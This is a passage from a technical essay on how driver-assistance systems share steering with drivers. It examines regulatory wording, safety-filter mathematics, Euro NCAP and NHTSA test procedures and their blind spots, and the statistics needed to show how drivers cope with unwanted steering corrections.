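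Stronger wording would not solve the problem. If a regulation stated that lane keeping "shall prevent" the driver from steering into an occupied lane, a single motorcycle missed by the radar would put the car in breach. The car could not comply anyway, because the driver has the right to override the system. If the regulation said "shall aim to" instead, a carmaker whose system often failed could blame the circumstances each time, and the authority would need crash and driving data to show otherwise.

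Regulation 171 also sets no minimum for controllability, which it defines as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition has occurred. The carmaker has to allow for the driver's reaction time "as relevant to the situation". Two carmakers could both describe their systems as controllable even if one assumes that drivers react in 0.8 seconds and the other assumes 1.5 seconds. At a lateral speed of 0.5 m/s, the car would move 0.35 m further before the driver responds under the longer assumption.

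### Trying to write the missing rule

A regulator who wanted to specify when a system must yield might begin with torque:

*The system shall yield when the driver's steering torque exceeds 3 N·m.*

This is precise, and a laboratory could check it in an afternoon. But the driver who steers towards the motorcycle is also pushing on purpose, so the system has to yield to her. Raising the threshold to 8 N·m would only mean that she has to push harder before it yields.

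The rule therefore has to mention the next lane:

*The system shall yield above 3 N·m unless the next lane is occupied.*

"Occupied" needs a definition, because a vehicle alongside clearly counts but one approaching from behind is harder to classify. Regulation 171 contains a detailed test for lane changes that the system itself carries out. The system must be designed so that an approaching vehicle does not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². If that vehicle has been in view for at least a second, its braking is counted from 0.4 seconds after the car's tyre crosses the line. The distance between the car and the approaching vehicle must also never fall below what the car travels in one second.

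Suppose the car is doing 108 km/h and a motorcycle is closing at 10 m/s. The motorcycle gains 4 m in the 0.4 seconds and another 16.7 m while it slows to the car's speed, and the car travels 30 m in one second:

required distance = 4 + 10² ÷ (2 × 3) + 30 = about 51 m

That margin is sensible for a machine that can wait for a better moment, but a system that used it to decide when to resist a driver would oppose many ordinary lane changes. In the earlier example, a driver pulled out 30 m ahead of a car closing at 10 m/s, and the other driver only had to brake gently. Without the one-second distance, the requirement falls to about 21 m, which would allow that lane change. The regulator could choose either figure or one in between, and the choice would determine how often drivers had to steer against the system's resistance.

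No choice of distance saves the rule from an emergency swerve like the one in Inagaki's tanker example. The regulator can add the road ahead:

*The system shall yield above 3 N·m unless the next lane is occupied and the road ahead is clear.*

If the forward sensors detect the braking tanker in time, the system now yields. But suppose the driver is behind a van and can see through its windows that a car further ahead has spun. Her car's sensors detect only the van, still moving at a steady speed, so the software classifies the road ahead as clear and the system resists when she swerves.

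The regulator might replace "is clear" with "is detected to be clear". The regulations use similar wording, which makes a rule testable, because a carmaker can't promise to respond to something its sensors have missed. But the system would then comply with the rule even while holding the driver behind the van. The regulator could instead require the system to yield whenever it can't be sure that the road is clear. In heavy rain or dense traffic, the system would then yield most of the time, and the driver who had overlooked the motorcycle would lose her protection.

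The rule can also make the system yield when it should not. If an empty cardboard box is lying in the driver's lane and the motorcycle is beside her door, the system has to let her swerve into the rider to avoid the box, because the road ahead is not clear. To prevent this, the system would have to compare the two collisions by estimating how heavy the box is and how badly the rider would be hurt.

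A rule that the system should resist unless the driver has seen the vehicle in the next lane would separate many of these cases. But driver monitoring can record only where she looked, which doesn't establish whether she noticed the vehicle. Each added condition helps in the case that prompted it but gives the system something else to detect, so more of the remaining errors come from what the sensors or the driver missed.

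### What formal methods can add

Formal methods replace the words of a rule with conditions that a computer can evaluate and that engineers can sometimes prove a system always satisfies. For example, an engineer might require that whenever the indicator is on and the radar detects no vehicle in the next lane within 50 m, the correction must fall below 1 N·m within 0.3 seconds. A program can then search a model of the software for any sequence of inputs that breaks this condition, including sequences that no test driver would think of trying. This is an improvement on "minimise". However, the condition relies on the indicator, so a system proven to satisfy it would also reduce its correction for a driver who had forgotten to cancel the indicator and was falling asleep.

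A safety filter avoids guessing the driver's intention. It passes her steering on unchanged if the result is safe, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest input that is safe. Take two cars side by side. Let *g* be the gap between them, *v* the speed at which the driver's car moves towards the other, and *b* the sideways deceleration that the filter can rely on. The margin *m* is the part of the gap that would be left if the filter began slowing the sideways movement now:

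*m* = *g* − *v*² ÷ (2*b*)

If the car accelerates sideways at *a*, the margin shrinks at a rate of *v* × (1 + *a* ÷ *b*). The filter limits this rate to *k* × *m*, so that the margin shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Rearranging gives the greatest sideways acceleration that the filter permits:

*a* ≤ *b* × (*k* × *m* ÷ *v* − 1)

With *b* = 2 m/s², *k* = 2 per second and a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, the limits are:

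| Gap left | Margin | Greatest sideways acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.94 m | 5.5 m/s² |
| 0.50 m | 0.44 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 0.31 m | 0.25 m | 0 |
| 0.20 m | 0.14 m | −0.9 m/s² |
| 0.06 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² |

A driver who moves sideways at a steady speed feels no intervention until the gap has shrunk to 0.31 m, when her tyre is 0.54 m past the line. The filter then begins to slow the movement, gently at first. Even with no margin left, it needs only the 2 m/s² that is reliably available, so in this model the cars never touch.

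The proof depends on the model, and the table assumes that the other vehicle holds its position, the sensors measure the gap correctly and the steering responds at once. If a motorcyclist might move 0.3 m towards the car, the filter has to subtract 0.3 m from the gap, so it starts to act when the tyre is 0.24 m past the line. A larger allowance protects more riders but disturbs more drivers, and mathematics can't determine the right balance. If the radar misses the motorcycle, the filter calculates an input that would be safe if the lane were empty.

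Conditions can also conflict. If the car cannot brake in time to avoid hitting the tanker and another car is alongside, a filter that has to avoid both vehicles will find no steering input that does so. Formal analysis can reveal such conflicts while engineers are still designing the system. The engineers then have to rank the collisions, which is the decision the regulator's rule could not settle.

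The guarantee also holds only if the driver cannot override the filter. If she can override it with 50 N of force, she can still hit the motorcycle, so the proof covers only drivers who yield to the filter. Regulations 79 and 171 require that the driver be able to override it. Regulation 157 would let the filter overrule the driver, but only while the car is driving itself and only when her input risks an imminent collision.

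## How the behaviour is tested and what the tests miss

Test laboratories need repeatable results, so they replace the driver with a steering robot or with hands that rest passively on the wheel. This lets them measure the car precisely, but they learn little about what happens when a surprised person steers against the system.

### How hard the wheel pushes

To test the EU's 50 N limit, the tester lets the car drift towards a lane line until the system intervenes, then steers against the correction and records the force at the steering wheel rim. The result is the peak force, so a force that lasts a tenth of a second can score the same as one that lasts three seconds.

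Euro NCAP sets a stricter limit, which a car must meet to earn points for driver acceptance. At 70 km/h, a robot steers the car towards a solid line, then holds the wheel at a fixed angle while the system applies torque to it. The laboratory repeats this on both sides at five lateral speeds from 0.2 to 0.6 m/s. The torque may not exceed 3 N·m, plus an allowance of 0.5 N·m. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, 3.5 N·m corresponds to a force of about 18 N at the rim, little more than a third of the legal limit.

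The correction must also be reasonably gentle. The carmaker can show this by limiting how fast the system turns the steering wheel to between 20 and 40 degrees per second, depending on lateral speed. Alternatively, it can show that two seconds after the car's closest approach to the road edge, the car has not swung back beyond the path it started on. A carmaker that fails these criteria can still appeal by arguing that drivers will accept the design.

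The torque test uses only solid lines, although drivers have more reason to cross dashed ones. A draft that Euro NCAP published in December 2024 also covered dashed lines and would have barred a system from opposing the driver for more than three seconds, but the July 2026 protocol includes neither provision. For vans, however, Euro NCAP limits the torque at dashed lines to 3.5 N·m if the correction is on by default and the van cannot recognise a deliberate crossing.

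### Drifts and overtaking vehicles

In the road-edge test, the car drifts towards grass or gravel on the passenger side at 50 to 100 km/h, with a lateral speed of 0.2 to 0.7 m/s. The robot releases the wheel before the system intervenes. The car fails if its tyre goes more than 10 cm over the edge.

In the overtaking tests, a soft target shaped like a car or a motorcycle approaches in the next lane, 10 km/h faster than the car under test. The laboratory times the run so that, without intervention, the target would hit the car's side. The indicator comes on before the steering starts in tests of intentional lane changes and stays off in tests of unintentional ones. The car fails if it touches the target car or comes within 0.3 m of an outline drawn around the motorcycle.

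Euro NCAP's intentional test resembles the case of the driver who steers towards the motorcycle, except that the robot has to stop steering before the intervention begins. From then on, the hands on the wheel stay passive, like those of an inattentive driver, whereas a person who means to change lane keeps steering. The test therefore shows that the car can return to its lane with the indicator on when nobody resists. A car could pass and still yield to the first 2 N·m of effort from a driver who has not looked.

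The tests also miss some higher speeds. Intentional lane changes are tested only up to 90 km/h, below normal motorway speed. Motorcycle targets faster than 80 km/h are too risky for routine track tests, so the car normally goes no faster than 70 km/h in physical runs. For faster runs, the carmaker supplies simulations or results from its own track. The closing speed of 10 km/h is also much lower than in the earlier example, where the motorcycle was 50 km/h faster than the car.

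Most of the score depends on the carmaker's own predictions. The seven drift, oncoming and overtaking scenarios have up to 242 combinations, counting every speed pairing in the tables. The carmaker predicts a pass or fail for each combination, and the laboratory checks five chosen at random from each scenario, or 35 in all. If one prediction in ten were wrong, all five checks in a scenario would still match the predictions about 59% of the time.

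None of these runs includes an attentive driver crossing a dashed line into an empty lane, which is the most common cause of unwanted interventions. The laboratory may check how the car responds to attentive drivers if the carmaker claims points for the Driver State Link, but the protocol sets no maximum rate of unwanted interventions.

### The American blind spot tests

NHTSA's research procedure for blind spot intervention includes a run in which the system should not intervene. *Test Procedure Verification for Blind Spot Intervention and Oncoming Traffic Safety Assist* (Manahan and Forkenbrock, 2019) describes a trial of a draft of this procedure with a BMW 540i. To imitate an intentional lane change, a robot steered the BMW towards the next lane at a lateral speed of 0.7 m/s and released the wheel within a quarter of a second of setting the course. The BMW was travelling at 45 mph (72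 km/h), and the target car beside it at either 45 or 50 mph.

| Target car's speed | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | Avoided, 0.56 m left | No intervention, collision | Avoided, 0.28 m left |
| 50 mph | Avoided, 0.78 m left | Avoided, 0.15 m left | Avoided, 0.58 m left |

The system intervened in five of six runs and prevented a collision each time it did. But the target car did not always hold its required speed in the 50 mph runs. Three nominally identical runs at 45 mph produced two successes and a collision, so a single run could have given either result.

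In the false-positive test, the robot completed a full lane change without releasing the wheel. The engineers recorded the range of the car's yaw rate, the speed at which it rotates, in baseline lane changes and counted any later reading outside that range as an intervention. They found none, but a robot strong enough to hold the wheel would also absorb a push from the steering motor, so the yaw rate might hardly change even though a human driver would have felt the push. Measuring the torque at the wheel as well would reveal such a push.

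Tests of a related function that protects against oncoming traffic show that a yaw-rate threshold can miss false interventions. NHTSA reports that a Mercedes E300 braked twice in false-positive runs, but only one of these turned the car fast enough to cross the threshold, and only briefly.

The Mercedes may also be less likely to intervene when the driver has signalled. In Manahan and Forkenbrock's preliminary results for one pair of speeds, the system intervened in three of five runs without the indicator and in none of three with it. If signalling does suppress the intervention, a driver who signals without seeing the other car loses that protection. The evidence is weak, because even if the indicator made no difference, all three interventions would fall among the five runs without it 18% of the time. The robot also steered the car out of danger in all eight runs, which may have prevented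 some later interventions.

In a later evaluation, which used an Audi A6 for the blind spot tests, NHTSA found that laboratories could carry out the draft procedures and meet their conditions. This shows that the tests are practical, but not whether they represent drivers. In December 2024, the agency decided to add blind spot intervention and lane keeping assist to its consumer ratings (NHTSA, 2025).

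### Rating how a car shares the steering

Euro NCAP also rates how lane centring responds when the driver steers, under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). At 72 km/h, with lane centring on and the indicator off, a robot turns the steering wheel one way for two seconds, then the other way for two seconds. In the first test, the tyre comes within about 15 cm of the lane line, as if the driver were avoiding a pothole. In the second, a partial lane change, the tyre goes about 50 cm over the line. The laboratory makes three runs, averages the peak torque, and repeats the test with lane centring off.

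A car earns all five points for steering effort if the torque with lane centring on is at most 2.5 N·m. Above that, the score depends on how much lane centring adds to the normal effort. A car whose torque rises from 2 to 3 N·m, an increase of 50%, gets three points, but one whose torque rises from 1 to 2.4 N·m gets all five, although the effort has more than doubled.

Another 20 points depend on what the system does. It must keep steering throughout the pothole test. It may stop during the partial lane change, but must resume by itself once the car is back in its lane. In a full lane change, it must stop opposing the driver and then resume in the new lane. A design that stops while the driver steers within the lane, as the Tesla and General Motors systems did in IIHS's similar tests, would lose these points. A car that earns less than half of the 25 points cannot earn driver monitoring points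 in Euro NCAP's main star rating.

This is the closest the consumer tests come to measuring cooperation, and it gives carmakers a reason to avoid the design behind many of the Autopilot crashes. But the procedure includes no vehicle in the next lane, so a system can earn full marks even if it would yield to a driver who is about to hit another vehicle.

### A driver who never yields and a driver who is absent

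A robot that controls the steering angle applies whatever torque it needs to hold that angle. It behaves like a driver with unlimited strength who never changes her mind. A released wheel is the opposite, because the correction turns it without any resistance from the driver. Human arms are somewhere between the two, and a simple model treats them as a spring:

driver torque = *k* × (intended wheel angle − actual wheel angle)

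Here *k* is the stiffness of the arms, in newton metres per degree. Suppose that the tyres resist with 0.3 N·m per degree and a driver has turned the wheel 6° to change lane, which takes 1.8 N·m. The system then pushes back with 3 N·m. With invented values for *k*, the wheel settles at these angles if the driver does not change what she is doing:

| Who has the wheel | Angle before the correction | Angle during the correction |
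|---|---|---|
| Robot holding the angle | 6° | 6° |
| Driver with stiff arms (*k* = 1) | 6° | 3.7° |
| Driver with relaxed arms (*k* = 0.2) | 6° | 0° |
| Nobody | 0° | 10° the other way |

The same correction removes more than a third of one driver's steering angle and cancels the other driver's lane change. The two standard tests produce results that neither driver would produce.

The difference also matters when the system yields. Suppose both drivers push harder until the wheel is back at 6°, which takes 4.8 N·m. If the motor then cuts out at once, the wheel swings to about 8° with stiff arms and 12° with relaxed ones before either driver can react. With typical steering at 72 km/h, an extra 6° could move the car up to half a metre further sideways within a second. A test with a robot that holds the wheel at 6° would show no swing.

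Real drivers respond less consistently than springs. A startled driver may tense her arms and then relax them, freeze with the wheel where it is, let go, or decide that the car must have detected something and steer back. Any of these responses can begin within the second or so that the system has to act.

Laboratories can script some of the driver's inputs. In the brake-support tests that NHTSA has kept in its ratings, the tester brakes one second after the collision warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, or about 4 m/s². One purpose is to check that pressing the pedal doesn't suppress automatic braking. A steering test could work similarly. Half a second after the system starts a correction, a steering robot would apply a set torque, say 3 N·m in one run and 6 N·m in the next, and leave the wheel free to move. The laboratory could then measure how long the system resists and how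 far the car swings when the resistance stops. This would be more informative than a test with the wheel locked, but only experiments with people can show which scripted inputs match what drivers do.

### Why a person can be surprised only once

Researchers have to hide the purpose of an experiment to study how surprised drivers react. Participants might drive in a simulator for 20 minutes, believing the study is about fuel use, before the wheel pushes against them for no visible reason. The researchers would record how far the car moves, how hard each person pushes back, and how many stay in their lane. After the first push, participants know what the wheel can do, so a second push doesn't measure how a surprised driver reacts.

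Drivers in Muslim and Itoh's study adapted quickly over repeated sessions. Most car owners will be even less prepared for their first intervention than those drivers were after reading the short manual.

Few of the experiments described so far show how people respond to a false intervention. The driver who resisted a mistaken lane change in Yan and colleagues' simulator showed that recovery is possible, but one success is almost no evidence of how often drivers fail to recover.

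Small samples give weak assurance even when every participant copes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people all cope is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If all 20 drivers in a study overcome a steering correction, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. All 20 could therefore succeed even if one in eight drivers in the wider population cannot overcome the correction.

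| People tested, all of whom cope | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of 20 participants fails, the bound on the failure rate rises to about 22%. Even a bound of 1% may be too weak for a common function. If a million drivers each felt one unwanted push a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a year.

Repeating the test with the same people adds less evidence than it seems to. Alzamili's decoupled wheel prevented all side collisions in 48 encounters within the system's limits. If those encounters were independent, the upper bound on the collision rate would be 6%. But 24 people met two such hazards each, and if each person tends to react the same way both times, the sample is effectively 24 and the bound is nearly 12%.

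Comparing designs takes more people still. If 15% of drivers fail to overcome one torque level and 5% fail to overcome another, researchers need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing three torque levels with three kinds of grip requires nine groups, or about 1,260 participants, each surprised once. Researchers can surprise drivers safely in a simulator, but people may take more risks when they can't be hurt. A test track feels more real, but researchers have to keep the push mild and the next lane empty, which excludes the most dangerous cases.

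### How the cases multiply

Even a perfect substitute for the driver would leave too many situations to test. A modest list of conditions looks like this:

| Condition | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | On, off | 2 |
| Grip | Firm, light, none | 3 |
| Gaze | Ahead, mirror, away from the road | 3 |
| Next lane | Empty, vehicle alongside, vehicle approaching | 3 |
| Line | Dashed, solid, road edge | 3 |
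| Speed | Low, medium, high | 3 |
| Lateral speed | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 m/s | 4 |

Multiplied together, these make 1,944 combinations. Some are impossible, such as a vehicle alongside where the road ends in grass, but most can happen. With three runs of each at ten minutes a run, the programme would take 972 hours, or about 24 working weeks for one car. Four kinds of weather and light would bring the total to 7,776 combinations. Testing each with lane centring on and off would double that. (Euro NCAP switches lane centring off for its lane departure tests.)

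Engineers can reduce the number of runs by choosing a set that includes every pair of values at least once, which takes fewer than 20 runs for this list. These runs would expose a fault that appears whenever the indicator is on and a vehicle is alongside. But the fault with the overlooked motorcycle may appear only when four conditions occur together: the indicator is on, the driver is looking ahead, her grip is firm and the motorcycle is beside her. The values of those four conditions can be combined in 54 ways, and 20 runs can include at most 20 of them.

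Testing only the hardest cases can miss failures in easier ones. In one condition at 80 km/h in NHTSA's braking tests, six car models performed better when they were 12 m behind a braking car than when they were 40 m behind, although the longer gap should have been easier. Some pedestrian braking systems failed at 10 km/h but succeeded at many higher speeds. Software often changes its behaviour at thresholds, so a system can pass two tests and still fail a case between them.

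### What simulation can add

A computer can run all 1,944 combinations overnight, with a thousand simulated drivers in each. Simulation is the best way to find combinations that make the software do something its designers did not expect, including ones too dangerous to test on a track.

Euro NCAP already accepts simulation as a basis for a carmaker's predictions and rewards its use. If only one of three standard track checks agrees with the prediction, a carmaker that used simulation keeps 33% of the points, while one that claimed the result without simulation gets none. If a track test shows that the simulation doesn't meet Euro NCAP's accuracy criteria, the carmaker loses this advantage for the whole group of scenarios. Comparing the simulation with track results gives good evidence about the simulated car but doesn't validate a simulated driver, because the track test uses only a robot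 and passive hands.

Researchers should test a driver model separately by fitting it to one group of people and checking its predictions on another, preferably for a first surprise they did not use to build it. They should also compare the spread of responses, because a model can match the average steering torque while leaving out the few people who let go of the wheel. Mbanisi and colleagues checked their simulated arms against eight people, which may be enough to estimate typical forces but is unlikely to reveal a reaction that occurs in one driver out of 50.

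Running a simulation more times can't correct a wrong assumption about how drivers behave. If a model assumes that 2% of drivers let go of the wheel and that half of those leave their lane, it will predict a failure rate of 1% however many times it is run. If 6% of real drivers let go and half of those leave their lane, the true rate is 3%. Simulation is therefore more useful for comparing two designs with the same simulated drivers than for estimating how many real drivers will lose control. Even the comparison can be wrong if drivers react differently to the two designs.

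### What cars on the road can show

Cars in use provide a much larger sample than a trial. If a million cars each make one unwanted correction a month, that is 12 million a year. A loss of control that followed one correction in 100,000 would occur 120 times a year, but a trial with 300 people would almost certainly miss it. The drivers' surprise, tiredness and distraction are also real, and they drive in rain and at roadworks.

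To use this evidence, the carmaker has to record more than crashes. A useful record would cover several seconds before and after each correction and include the driver's and motor's torque, the indicator, the car's position in the lane and any vehicles the radar detected. A driver who pushes through a correction and settles in the next lane probably meant to go there. If she crosses the line and comes straight back, she may have been drifting or avoiding a pothole, and the record alone may not show which.

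The record also omits anything the car's sensors fail to detect. If the radar misses a motorcycle, the log shows a lane change into an empty lane, and a near miss leaves no trace unless the driver brakes or swerves. Drivers who have switched the system off contribute no data, although they are likely to include those who experienced the worst interventions. A carmaker's crash count may also leave out most minor collisions, a problem NHTSA encountered in its Autopilot investigation.

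Euro NCAP requires carmakers to show, with data from real driving, that their systems still work in conditions such as rain, darkness or low sun, and that they recognise different vehicles and lane markings. This data covers much of what tests on a dry, well-lit track miss about the sensors, but it does not measure how drivers respond.

Crash statistics measure the outcome that matters most, but they take a long time to collect. If two cars in 1,000 had a lane-change crash each year and a new design prevented a tenth of these crashes, analysts would need about 750,000 car-years of data on each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time they had collected that much data, the carmaker might have changed the software several times. Crash statistics also measure only the net effect, so a system that prevented 100 crashes and caused 20 would look the same as one that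 prevented 80 and caused none.

A carmaker could learn more by randomly assigning each car one of two approved settings, such as an override threshold of 2.5 or 3 N·m. Differences in corrections, overrides and deactivations would then come from the setting rather than from the kind of people who buy each model. Owners could fairly expect to be told that they were in the trial. Random assignment would still not reveal what the radar had missed.

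### Retesting after a software update

Euro NCAP tests a new car as the laboratory receives it. A later update can change the override threshold, how the camera detects lane lines or the model that predicts lane changes, and the published result then describes the old software.

An update that changes only one threshold is fairly easy to check. Engineers can repeat the torque measurements and the drift and overtaking tests, then compare the results with the old ones. A retrained prediction model is harder to check, because its behaviour may have changed anywhere among the 1,944 combinations, including in cases the old version handled well.

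Carmakers can also feed old recordings from the road into the new software, which quickly shows where the new version would have intervened and the old one did not. But the recording cannot show how the driver would have reacted. If the new software had pushed half a second earlier, she might have stopped steering, pushed back or looked in the mirror, but her recorded actions stay the same. From that point on, engineers again need a driver model, with all its uncertainties.

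Releasing the update to a small group of cars first shows how real drivers respond. If the first 3,000 new interventions, each with a different driver, cause no loss of control, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. This is enough to catch a serious mistake before it reaches every car, but not to show that the new version is safer than the old one if both fail less than once in 1,000 interventions.
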